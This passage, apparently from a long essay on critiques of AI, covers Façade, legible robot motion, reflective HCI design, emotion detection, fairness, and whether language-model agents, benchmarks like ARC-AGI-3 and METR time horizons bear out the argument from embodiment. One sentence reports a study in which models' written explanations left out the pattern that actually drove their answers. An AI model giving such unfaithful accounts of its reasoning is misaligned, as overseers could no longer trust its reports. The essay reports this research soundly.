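4. When the beat ends, a part of the program called the drama manager chooses another. It considers only beats whose preconditions hold, and favours those that keep the tension rising towards a crisis.

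The drama manager returns to something like planning, since it selects events to serve an aim for the whole evening. With reactive behaviours alone, Grace and Trip could bicker plausibly for ever without their marriage reaching a crisis. Mateas and Stern set the aim for the drama as a whole, so the story can have a direction without the characters being rational agents.

Mateas and Stern wrote roughly 2,500 short exchanges and grouped them into 27 beats, of which a player sees only some on each visit. Sengers had found that one silent lamp needed few transitions. Conversation takes much more writing, because the author has to anticipate what people might say, and Mateas and Stern had to do this for every topic they wanted the couple to discuss.

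*Façade* won the grand jury prize at the Slamdance independent games festival in 2006. Many players treated it as a drama and tried to save or wreck the couple's marriage. Others tested it with insults and absurd remarks, and found that the word "melon" could get them thrown out of the flat, apparently because the rules treated it as a sexual comment. Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern had chosen the story partly to disguise such failures. A quarrelling couple who ignore or misunderstand a guest's remark seem self-absorbed, but the same behaviour from contented hosts would look like a fault in the program.

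In 2007 Steven Dow, Mateas and colleagues had twelve people play *Façade* in three ways: typing to the characters on an ordinary computer, speaking to them on the same computer, and meeting them as life-size figures in a real room through a head-mounted display. Players felt more present in the room version, but they were not necessarily more engaged. Some found it easier to play along when a screen separated them from the argument. All three versions had the same characters, so the study does not test the value of ABL or the drama manager. The study was small, but its results count against the idea that more bodily involvement makes for a better experience.

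### Agents with work to do

A character in a drama succeeds if people find it believable, but a robot sent to fetch medicine succeeds only if it brings the medicine. Sengers accepted that incoherence often does not matter in a tool. A vacuum cleaner that jumps from vacuuming to wandering about leaves the floor no dirtier, and nobody minds when a text editor switches abruptly from writing to printing. She thought that incoherence does matter when someone has to understand a machine to work with it, such as when steering a partly autonomous robot remotely. She also doubted that her methods would help much with abstract reasoning programs, such as theorem provers, because they have no visible behaviour to organise.

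Later experiments support Sengers's view for robots that people can see. In a study published in 2011, Leila Takayama, Doug Dooley and Wendy Ju showed 273 people animated films of a robot attempting tasks such as opening a door. In some films, the robot appeared to think before acting, for instance by looking over the door first. People who watched these films were more confident that they understood what the robot was doing. The study is close to the one that Sengers never carried out, although its ideas came from animation.

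Anca Dragan and her colleagues went further and gave the idea a mathematical form in 2013. Suppose that a robot arm reaches for one of two cups standing side by side. A straight path is efficient, but a person watching can't tell which cup it is going to until late in the movement. Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa defined the legibility of a path *ξ* as

$$L(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

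*G*\* is the cup the robot is reaching for, and *P* is the probability an observer assigns to that cup after watching the path up to time *t*. The movement ends at *T*. The weight *f*(*t*) is larger at the start, so the robot scores more for making its aim clear early.

Suppose the observer judges at three moments with weights 3, 2 and 1. On the straight path, her probabilities for the right cup might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives a score of (1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.6. If the arm swings out towards the side of the right cup, they might be 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which gives (2.1 + 1.8 + 1) / 6, or about 0.82. Like the Patient's double take, the swing helps an observer understand what the agent is doing. In a 2015 experiment on human-robot collaboration, Dragan and colleagues found that legible movements led to smoother cooperation than movements designed only to be efficient or to match what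 people expected.

To calculate *P*, the engineers assumed that observers expect the robot to move efficiently towards its goal. They used the rational agent as a model of the observer's expectations, and so reached something close to Sengers's conclusion that designers should plan an agent's behaviour around the person watching. Sengers had published the general idea fifteen years earlier, but the engineers didn't need Laing or a critique of Descartes to arrive at it. A roboticist could have found it by watching a colleague reach for a cup.

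Much of what makes *Façade* work does not transfer to programs that do practical tasks. When *Façade* misunderstands a player, the mistake can pass as a sign of the characters' troubled marriage. A travel agent's program could not explain away its mistakes like this. The audience of a drama wants to believe and will repair many errors, as Collins found that users of expert systems do, but a customer cannot correct a wrong flight booking by interpreting it generously.

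Expressive cues also take time, and the Patient's double take delays the start of its exercise. That delay is harmless in a junkyard but might be unacceptable in a robot that has to stop a person from falling. A more serious danger is that the designer writes the cue separately from the code that makes the decision. A delivery robot programmed to turn its head before it crosses a road will look attentive even when its sensors have missed an oncoming car.

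## Critical technical practice in interface design and machine learning, 2004–2026

On 26 April 2004, Sengers held a workshop in Vienna on "reflective HCI" with Paul Dourish, Janet Finlay and Peter Wright. HCI, or human–computer interaction, is the field that designs interfaces and studies how people use them. In her call for participants, *Workshop on artistic / humanistic approaches to Human-Computer Interaction* (2003), Sengers suggested rethinking HCI as a critical technical practice, Agre's name for technical work that keeps criticising its own concepts. She invited artists and literary scholars as well as computer scientists.

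The workshop added to the literature and did not change any system, but the idea lasted. In *Double Binds and Double Blinds* (2015), Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers called critical work in HCI "a vibrant research program". They wrote that AI researchers, by contrast, had adopted the techniques in Pengi and ignored the criticism behind them.

### Why HCI?

AI researchers asked their critics for a better program. According to Agre, they also answered the charge that their programs misrepresented human knowledge by saying that they were modelling knowledge as such. An interface designer can't give that answer. If people don't behave as she assumed, they press the wrong button, and her product fails by her own standards. Suchman's recordings of baffled photocopier users were therefore plainly relevant to HCI, though a planning researcher could call them irrelevant.

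Critics also found sympathetic readers in HCI. Scandinavian researchers had been designing software with trade unions since before Agre finished his thesis, and Suchman's book was well known. Khovanskaya and colleagues think HCI's community of critically trained researchers probably allowed bolder methods than mainstream reviewers alone would have. But critical designers still had to convince the mainstream that their systems worked.

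Blythe and Light (2004), in *Usable Reflexivity*, a paper for the workshop, mentioned the common complaint that HCI lacked a theoretical basis. Blackwell (2025), in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, describes HCI researchers as perennially nervous that, without a single theory of measurable human behaviour, they will lose out to more technical colleagues. This insecurity may partly explain why HCI was open to humanist critiques, since a field with no agreed theory has less to defend against newcomers. But persuading interface researchers did not mean persuading the engineers who built the underlying systems.

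The idea also found some acceptance within AI. In *Reflective HCI Workshop*, a blog post announcing the workshop, Mateas (2003) described his own Expressive AI as a critical technical practice within AI. But he was making interactive drama, in which the audience's interpretation is the whole point. His case suggests that the critique does well in any department where people's interpretations count as results.

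### Reflective design

Sengers, in *Culturally Embedded Computing*, named Agre's idea as the main basis of her group's approach at Cornell. In 2005 Sengers, Boehner and colleagues, in *Reflective Design*, developed it into a method. By reflection they meant becoming aware of assumptions that usually go unnoticed, so that people can choose whether to keep them. Their six principles ask designers to:

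1. look for what their field leaves out;
2. examine the preconceptions they personally bring to a project;
3. help users reflect on their own lives;
4. build technology that users can doubt and reinterpret;
5. make reflection part of using the technology, instead of a separate exercise;
6. learn from users and share their own concerns with them.

Their main example was a handheld guide for an art museum. Such guides passed information from experts to novices reasonably well, but did little for other parts of a visit, such as being among strangers who are looking at the same things. The designers first added a channel for visitors' comments. Few people used it, and a common explanation was that they had nothing valuable to say. The designers concluded that visitors, too, had learned to see themselves as novices.

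In the next version, each visitor designed a small personal mark, which the guide attached to every object she looked up. Later visitors could find out who else had been there as easily as who had made the object. One visitor noticed an object with a single mark and wondered whether the mark's owner was "a kindred spirit".

Online shops already told customers what other people had bought, so an engineer could have thought of the feature without critical theory. But shops use this information to steer customers towards popular goods. The museum guide recommended nothing, and the visitor who found a kindred spirit was looking at an unpopular object. Critical theory probably contributed more to the decision not to recommend objects than to the feature itself.

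Agre had used criticism to get past technical impasses. Sengers and colleagues pointed out that the museum guide had no impasse to overcome, but they wanted designers to reflect anyway. This made the method more widely useful but removed a check on the critic's claims. Agre's critique had to explain RA's difficulty with its blocks, which other engineers could also see. If a device already works, the critic decides what is missing, and an engineer can deny that anything is.

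The group also changed how it evaluated its designs. It built a program for long-distance couples that showed a small circle on each partner's screen. When one partner clicked, the other's circle turned bright red and then faded over twelve hours. Five couples tried the program and filled in a daily logbook with prompts to, among other things, invent their own rating scales. One person added a scale for whether the program was driving the couple apart and marked it 4 out of 7.

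Sengers and colleagues took such scepticism as a sign that people were reflecting. But people who are asked about their relationship every day by researchers will probably reflect on it even without the red circle. The group came to regard the logbook as part of the experience, which is honest but makes it hard to tell what the circle contributed. They admit in the paper that the method gives little guidance on which of two designs is better, and that they were still working out how to recognise a failure.

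### Is emotion something to detect?

In 1997 Rosalind Picard of MIT published the book that launched affective computing, which aims to let computers recognise and respond to emotion. Although this looks like a remedy for the hyperrational agent, Boehner, DePaula and colleagues (2007) argue in *How emotion is made and measured* that it often kept the old picture of the mind and added emotion to it. In that picture, an emotion is a piece of information, a definite state inside a person that a machine can detect and pass on.

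Boehner and colleagues propose that people partly make their emotions in interaction. Someone may feel vaguely uneasy, say something sharp, see how a friend reacts, and only then decide that she is angry. Her decision also depends on her culture's ideas of what deserves anger. On the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk, the anthropologist Catherine Lutz studied *song*, which she translated as justifiable anger. People feel it towards someone who takes too much at a shared meal or shirks work, and they tell boisterous children that their behaviour will make others *song*. A pulse monitor could detect the arousal, but not that someone had broken a rule.

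Boehner and colleagues hold that culture helps to produce an emotion as well as name it. They reject a weaker version of this view because it treats cultures as different lists of the same kind of thing. An engineer could accommodate the weaker version by adding "justifiable anger" to the program's list of states and giving the program more context. Lutz's example fits both versions.

Whether a system interprets facial expressions or leaves that to people matters in practice, even if the theoretical question is never settled. FAIM filmed people as they typed instant messages, sorted their expressions into seven states such as "confused", and sent a matching cartoon. EmoteMail put black-and-white snapshots of the writer's face beside the paragraphs of an e-mail and left the reader to interpret them. A reader who knows that the writer always frowns when typing will interpret the frown better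 than a classifier without that information.

Members of the group had worked on two office displays that show the contrast more fully:

| | Miro | Affector |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A shared space in an office building | Two adjoining offices, occupied by friends |
| Input | Answers to an online survey about mood | Video from each office, with readings such as light and movement |
| What the program does | Averages the answers and turns them into an abstract animation, with yellow for happy and blue for sad | Distorts the video according to rules that the two friends set |
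| Model of emotion | Built in | None |
| Question for evaluators | Do people read the right mood from the display? | Does the display help the friends interpret each other? |

Miro failed its own test because people could not read the office's mood from it. But they often stopped in front of it in pairs and talked. One person told another that Miro showed a lot of stress because of grant application deadlines. This misread the survey, but it told the listener something about the office that Miro could not detect. The designers of Affector set out to encourage this kind of conversation. They left out a model of emotion, partly because of Brooks's argument that a machine can behave in complex ways without internal representations. The humanist project thus took its central technical idea from an engineer who had denied any debt to Heidegger.

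Here the critique changed both a system and its evaluation, but the new evaluation is much easier to pass. If a mistaken reading counts as a success because it starts a conversation, a display driven by random numbers might do just as well. Someone could have tested this by secretly disconnecting Miro from the survey for a week and comparing what people said in front of it. The evidence for Affector is also weak. According to Khovanskaya and colleagues, its designers were also its users, though they had a third collaborator act as outside evaluator.

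Some systems can't work without detecting emotion. A helpline that answers its most distressed callers first must guess which callers those are, and it can't wait for them to work out what they feel.

Psychologists later reached part of the same conclusion through empirical research. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on facial expressions and concluded that nobody can reliably infer an emotion from a face alone. In 2022 Microsoft said it would withdraw the emotion-detecting feature of its face-analysis service, citing, among other reasons, the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. This decision did not require Microsoft to accept that people make emotions together.

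### When users will not reflect

Khovanskaya and colleagues described what went wrong in three of their own projects. One was a program that displayed patterns of wording in American political news, so that readers would notice how each source framed an issue. Regular readers of political news used it for at least eight weeks during the 2012 election campaign. Many used it to find out which sources were biased, whereas the designers believed that every report frames its subject and wanted readers to compare the frames.

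The designers had not told participants what the program was for, because if they had explained framing, they could not have credited the program with any reflection that followed. As a result, few participants reflected in the way the designers had hoped. The designers describe this as a double bind and blame standards of evaluation that HCI inherited from experimental psychology.

Those standards are justified because participants often try to give researchers the result they seem to want. The designers could easily resolve the conflict by explaining framing to every participant and giving only half of them the program. If that half then noticed more about how news stories were framed, the explanation alone could not account for the difference.

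In another project they put up posters at a farmers' market with deliberately provocative proposals, including ropes and poles that would rearrange themselves to keep the crowd moving. They left their university's name off to avoid influencing the responses. Some visitors thought the market's managers were seriously planning these changes and complained. The managers asked for a disclaimer and later declined to allow more "surveys". With this change in evaluation method, the researchers could treat the hostility as evidence that people valued the market as a meeting place, but they lost the cooperation of the people they wanted to work with.

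### Fairness outside the program

By the late 2010s, many machine learning researchers were working on mathematical definitions of fairness. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues warned that this work considered programs apart from the people and institutions around them, so a program could meet a definition of fairness even if the larger system it belonged to did not.

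Suppose a program advises judges on whom to detain before trial, and wrongly labels 30% of harmless defendants as dangerous in each of two groups. By one common definition, it treats the groups equally. But a researcher who checks only the program will miss any difference in how judges act on its labels. If judges detain 90% of labelled defendants from the first group and 60% from the second, they will jail 27% of harmless defendants from the first group and 18% from the second because of the program's errors.

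Selbst and his colleagues described four other traps. A program that suits one setting may do harm in another. A formula may leave out part of what people mean by fairness, such as the chance to contest a decision. A new tool may change how people around it behave. Sometimes the best remedy involves no new technology. They recommended drawing the system's boundary to include people and institutions.

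The paper gave researchers a vocabulary and a list of things to check, so it changed the literature more directly than it changed any system. The economist Alex Albright reached its first point from court records. In a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, also from 2019, Albright found that judges overrode the recommended leniency more often for Black defendants with moderate risk scores than for similar white defendants.

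Other writers asked how technical workers become critics. In *Critical Technical Awakenings* (2021), Maya Malik and Momin Malik started from Agre's essay and discussed other computer scientists who had described waking up from a narrowly technical outlook. They compared these changes to what the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire called critical consciousness, and hoped that teachers could encourage more of them. Their examples show that people's aims can change in this way, but not how often they do, because engineers who read the critics and stay unmoved seldom write about it.

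### Makers and critics

Blackwell worked as an AI engineer at the same time as Agre and is now a professor at Cambridge. He recalls Agre's worry about the names programmers give to parts of their code. A program runs exactly the same whether a function in it is called "understand" or "f17", but the first name makes it easier to claim in a paper that the program understands.

Blackwell thinks Agre wanted the people who build AI to be better educated about the questions they claim to answer. People worried about the ethics of AI often read Agre as wanting humanists to guide engineers, but Blackwell doubts this, and he adds that Agre expected little from philosophers who built nothing. In Blackwell's view, the important divide is between people who make things and people who observe and criticise them, and both kinds work in the sciences and the humanities.

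The migraine project supports him, since the anthropologists supplied observations and other people decided what to program. But Suchman found out what was wrong with the copier's help system without building it. She needed access to the machine and colleagues who would listen. Blackwell also wonders whether one person can be both maker and critic. Agre, Sengers and Mateas have all been both, though Agre then left AI and Sengers moved to HCI. Blackwell's essay adds to the literature, but he has also worked on simple notations that would let people program for themselves as an alternative to AI.

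Sireesh Gururaja tried to be both an engineer and a critic at a start-up he joined in 2018 to build language software for financial analysis. One of its speech-to-text programs was trained on recordings of executives and analysts discussing quarterly results. Most of the executives were men, so Gururaja proposed checking whether the program worked worse for women. By his account, his manager made it clear that the company would not act on any problem he found unless fixing it improved the program's score on the same recordings.

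A hypothetical example shows how much such a condition matters. If women speak 12% of the words, and the program gets 20% of their words wrong but only 10% of men's, its overall error rate is 11.2%. Reducing women's error rate to 10% would lower the overall rate by 1.2 points, while reducing men's to 8.5% would lower it by about 1.3 points and widen the gap between women and men.

David Gray Widder faced a milder version of the problem as a doctoral student. Microsoft Research hired him to interview engineers about why they could not use its guidance on responsible AI, a booklet of procedures. He says his employers expected complaints about things like print size. When he asked engineers whether their managers supported them in following the guidance, his employers judged that the question introduced bias and went beyond the study's scope. They asked him to take more interview training.

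Both men are describing their own disputes, and their managers might describe the disputes differently. An employer may also limit a study it pays for. Still, a manager's support, or lack of it, is an obvious possible reason for following or ignoring a procedure, so leaving it out would have weakened the study even by the company's own standards. Neither dispute changed a product, although Widder says his led him to rethink what an interview is.

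The two later worked with Suchman on a large collection of calls for research proposals that the US Department of Defense issued between 2007 and 2023. They argued that even calls for "basic" research drew academics into military aims, and that praise for a technology's progress was often followed by one remaining problem that needed more money. Gururaja built a search tool for the collection, so this time the critics did build a working system, though its purpose was to support their criticism. In 2025 the three wrote that collaborators from different disciplines should question the problem they are given as well as help solve it.

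### Institutions or a weak offer?

One explanation for critics' small influence on engineering is that they offered engineers too little that was useful. This is simpler than the explanations critics tend to give, which are funding, metrics and careers.

Military funding did not prevent this criticism. A foundation created to support military research paid for the first five years of Agre's graduate studies. It knowingly gave fellowships to several students who opposed militarism, and Agre spent many funded months reading phenomenology and literary theory. Gururaja had a Defense Department grant when he began studying the department's calls for proposals. Funders may still have influenced which ideas other researchers took up, as Agre suspected in the case of Pengi.

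Metrics explain more than obscure philosophy does. Gururaja offered his employer an ordinary measurement, and his manager still ruled out most uses of it in advance. The manager may have been right that customers would not pay for the improvement, but that is a business reason and would not show that the proposal was poor.

The best evidence for the simpler explanation comes from HCI. Critical designers had a more sympathetic audience there than Agre had found in AI, but ten years after the workshop they still had trouble showing that their devices made people reflect. They produced new kinds of prototype and new ways of questioning users, but few results that would have helped an engineer with a product to finish choose a design.

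Career changes may make both problems worse. Agre left AI when he had said what he wanted to say in programs. Gururaja left industry for a doctorate so that criticism could be part of his job, but found that university research on language software also responded to industry's priorities and treated audits for bias as a sideline. When engineers who become critical leave the places where systems are built, fewer people remain to show their former colleagues what the criticism would mean for the next design, and the critics lose touch with the details that might have made it useful.

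## Language models and the argument from embodiment, 2020–2026

By 2020, engineers at large companies were building language models, which are programs they train to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. These AI systems have no body and have never done physical tasks such as filling a kettle or looking for a cup.

In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller argued that no language model could learn what words mean from text alone. They imagined a clever octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two castaways send each other. One castaway then writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so Bender and Koller thought it would not be able to give a useful reply. They put a similar plea to GPT-2, a language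 model released in 2019, and got nonsense back, though today's models respond to such pleas with sensible advice.

How much this hurts the critique depends on what exactly a critic is claiming. Critics of the disembodied agent have often made several of these claims together:

- Intelligence needs a body.
- Intelligence needs background understanding, which nobody can write down as rules.
- Agency, the capacity to act, belongs to people and their surroundings together, and not to an individual.

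Language models contradict the unqualified claim that intelligence requires a body, at least for work in text and code. A critic can still make the weaker claim that models depend on text written by people with bodies. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), notes that a child learns to speak among people with whom it shares a world, whereas a language model learns the statistics of what such people have written. This is correct, but it only requires the writers to have had bodies, and the same is true of any book. It does suggest that models should be weakest at whatever people do with their bodies and never describe.

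### What nobody had to write down

In 1972 Winograd pointed out that readers of the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", readers take it to mean the demonstrators, which requires knowing something about councils and protests. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test made up of pairs of sentences like these. The best program in a 2016 competition got 58% right, not much better than guessing. By 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had reached 90% with a language model they trained further on thousands of similar problems.

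Vid Kocijan and colleagues declared the Winograd Schema Challenge defeated in 2022, but did not conclude that language models had common sense. A model can sometimes pick the right answer just because certain words tend to occur together. Still, critics had used sentences like those in the test to show what programs lacked.

Dreyfus's claim that nobody can write down background understanding does not apply to language models, because their builders never tried to write it down. Cyc's builders typed in facts one at a time, whereas training a language model adjusts billions of numbers until its predictions improve, and nobody can look up the rule about permits among those numbers. If anything, Cyc's failure and the success of training support Dreyfus. But he and Winograd sometimes drew the bolder conclusion that a computer could never deal with matters its programmers had not anticipated, which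 has turned out to be false.

Another reply is that readers supply all the understanding they see in a model's output. The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) that the output of language models looks impressive partly because competent speakers project meaning onto it. If the image generator DALL-E responds to a request for a self-portrait with a picture of a white man, the idea that the program sees itself that way comes from the user. Collins had made a similar point about expert systems. But engineers now test models on tasks such as writing programs that run and winning games, where success doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation.

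### Act, read, revise

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent out of it, engineers connect it to a program called a harness, which carries out the actions that the model names. The loop goes like this:

1. The harness gives the model a task, a list of available actions and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then names an action, such as running the tests on a piece of software.
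3. The harness performs the action and adds the result to the record, for example an error message.
4. The model processes the longer record and names another action, which may correct the last one.

Shunyu Yao and colleagues popularised this loop in 2022 under the name ReAct. Their example was a cook who finds no salt and uses soy sauce and pepper instead, like the guest in the strange kitchen who settled for instant coffee. In a text-based simulation of household chores, their model completed 71% of the tasks when it wrote down reasoning between actions and 45% when it only acted.

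This is close to what Agre wanted from RA, which decided afresh at every moment what to do. But Yao and colleagues did not get the idea from him. They cited psychologists such as Lev Vygotsky on how people use inner speech to guide themselves. They also wanted to solve an engineering problem, which was that models made up facts when they reasoned without acting and lost track of the task when they acted without reasoning.

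Blackwell calls the architecture of language models "essentially reactive". He thinks that they only imitate, and that the term "agentic AI" hides this by treating prompts as though they were program instructions. Chapman objected to calling Pengi "reactive" because the program had a small memory. His objection applies more strongly to language models, since the record in the loop can run to hundreds of pages.

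### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and guess the goal. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

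On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different results for OpenAI's newest model:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between moves | Notes that it has chosen to carry forward | Its own hidden reasoning as well, with long histories condensed |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Worst score at any level of reasoning effort | 17.5% | 96.7% |
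| Purpose | To compare models from different companies under the same conditions | To find out how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed |

OpenAI had already studied the effect of memory on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe reading the model's failed games. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising long records raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

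According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, many researchers objected that Astra's top score relied on a software adapter that OpenAI's rivals cannot use. That is a good reason not to compare the score with rivals' scores, but a weaker reason to dismiss it, because the adapter gives the model no information about the games. It lets the model keep its earlier thinking, as every human player does. ARC Prize still thinks that a truly general system should manage with the Standard harness, where it has to choose what to write down. The gap between Astra's scores with the adapter and with the Standard harness is therefore roughly what it loses when it has to rely on its own notes.

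The same model does well or badly depending on the software around it, so a score belongs to the model and its harness together. This doesn't prove that agency lies in the surroundings, because an engineer can call the combination of model and harness the agent. That agent would still lack the other people whom Suchman found missing from "situated" robots.

The results are stronger evidence against the claim that an agent needs a body to learn from experience. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It therefore needed less experience of an unfamiliar environment than people did. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

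Astra's notes would also have surprised Agre, who thought that objective records of this sort almost always got in an agent's way. One note gives the turn number and records the player at (24, 20), empty-handed and facing west. In a separate trial with tools for writing code, Astra wrote a program to search a maze, extended it to handle combat and moving guards, and wrote another to check its predictions against the screen. Together these programs are a world model and a planner, both of which Brooks and Agre had rejected. Designers of classical planners in the 1970s entered the operators beforehand, whereas Astra was given no description of the world and had to learn what each move did by acting.

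### Do agents follow their plans?

In 2023 Archiki Prasad and colleagues built an agent that uses plans much as Suchman thought people do. It first tries to do a task directly, and breaks it into smaller tasks only if it fails. In the simulated household, its success rate was up to 28 percentage points higher than that of the other methods they tested, which included making a whole plan in advance. In 2025 Davide Paglieri and colleagues varied how often an agent planned while playing a survival game. The agent did better when it planned now and then than when it planned before every move or never planned.

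Both teams had practical motives. A plan made in advance fails if one step fails, and planning at every step uses a lot of computing time. They reached something like Suchman's view by counting successes, which she had not done. Their results give engineers a reason to accept that view without relying on ethnomethodology.

It is less certain that the written reasoning guides the agent. Mudit Verma and colleagues found in 2024 that ReAct's performance depended mainly on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the new task, and that changing the reasoning made little difference. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. After seeing multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A, models tended to choose A on new questions and justify it without mentioning the pattern. Suchman had warned that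 people's accounts of their actions also leave things out. The experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that stored reasoning affects later moves in newer models, though OpenAI's headline figure combines the effect of storing reasoning with that of summarising long records.

A larger difference from situated action is what the agent can detect. The anthropologist Paul Kockelman distinguishes co-text, the words near a word, from context, which includes the things in the world that the words refer to. He thinks language models have almost no access to context, but his discussion leaves out the important case, models connected to other software. If an agent runs a program that crashes, the error message comes from the crash, not from anything someone wrote on the internet years ago.

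Even so, the agent has access only to what its tools return, as the photocopier had access only to what its sensors registered. Suppose an agent is arranging a meeting and finds everyone's calendar free at five. Anyone in the office could have told it that two of the attendees pick up their children then. The engineers could add this to the calendar, but only after somebody notices it is missing.

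### Hours of work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, and defined a model's 50% time horizon as the human time for tasks that the model completes half the time. The method assumes that a model with horizon *h* completes a task that takes people time *t* with probability

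$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the model should complete about 77% of three-hour tasks and 23% of 48-hour tasks.

The figures have risen very quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that when she made her forecasts in January, the best horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and she guessed it would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra does not take the estimate literally, because METR has few very long tasks and has only guessed how long people need for many of them. In November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that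 these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Another problem is that the formula assumes each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

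The most interesting result in METR's original study for the claim about background understanding is that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. The contractors were competent programmers, but they were unfamiliar with the code. A model's time horizon measured in contractors' hours may therefore be much shorter when measured in the hours of someone who already knows the job.

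Results from real workplaces are less impressive than those on the benchmark. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks there than on the benchmark. It also argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

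This is what one would expect if office work depends on things nobody has written down, but models may also do worse at it just because they have had less practice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can easily train models to produce them. One could test whether the missing background can be written down by having an experienced colleague write the model a long briefing and seeing whether it closes most of the gap.

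### Hands

Brooks returned to the argument about bodies in September 2025 with the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Several companies were trying to teach humanoid robots to use their hands by training them on videos of people at work. Brooks thought the videos left out the most important information, which is what the hands feel. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He described an experiment by Roland Johansson in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in about seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and took about four times as long, though she could see just as well.

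Brooks also disputed the expectation that robots will repeat the success of language models. Engineers had spent decades learning how to record speech, pictures and text in forms that keep what matters to people, and the models were trained on the result. Engineers have no comparable way of recording touch, so there is no huge collection of touch data for robots to learn from. This is an engineering argument, as his usually are, but it agrees with Dreyfus's point that people with manual skills know things they could not list.

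The best reply comes from remote-controlled robots. An operator with only camera images and no sense of touch can make a pair of robot arms fold a shirt or tie a shoelace, so the images must contain enough information for those tasks. In December 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots with simple grippers turning a key, washing a greasy pan and making a peanut butter sandwich after training on remote-controlled demonstrations. The robots were not reliable, and human operators have a lifetime of experience handling objects. Still, touch is evidently less necessary than Brooks's match example suggests.

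Factories are easier for robots than kitchens. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. At one part every ten seconds, that would mean a mistake about every four minutes. A system that can beat most people at an unfamiliar game still has trouble with work that a new factory worker learns in a morning. A critic who had given up the plain claim about bodies would predict this weakness, because people have written a great deal about games and very little about how they handle objects by touch.

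### Catalogues, puppets and speakers

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who debate whether models are intelligent agents have misunderstood what the models are. It compares the models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others know. A price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number, and a language model condenses a vast amount of writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is, in effect, getting help from thousands of earlier applicants.

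The comparison draws attention to questions that talk of agents obscures, such as who gets paid for the writing. It also leads to the prediction that a model that reproduces typical patterns should be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare ones, and so may make culture more uniform. Farrell and colleagues suggest that engineers could counteract this by having models with different perspectives debate each other.

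Farrell and colleagues' contrast between such technologies and real agents has held up less well. They write that agents act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models in the light of evidence and set new goals, and they thought AI systems were far from doing this. Their conclusion puts language models in the same class as library card catalogues. Eighteen months later, Astra was exploring unfamiliar games, working out their rules and correcting its mistakes, which no card catalogue can do. It did not choose to play the games, so the point about new goals may stand. Farrell and colleagues could drop the contrast and keep most of their argument, since a teacher passes on what other people know and is also an agent.

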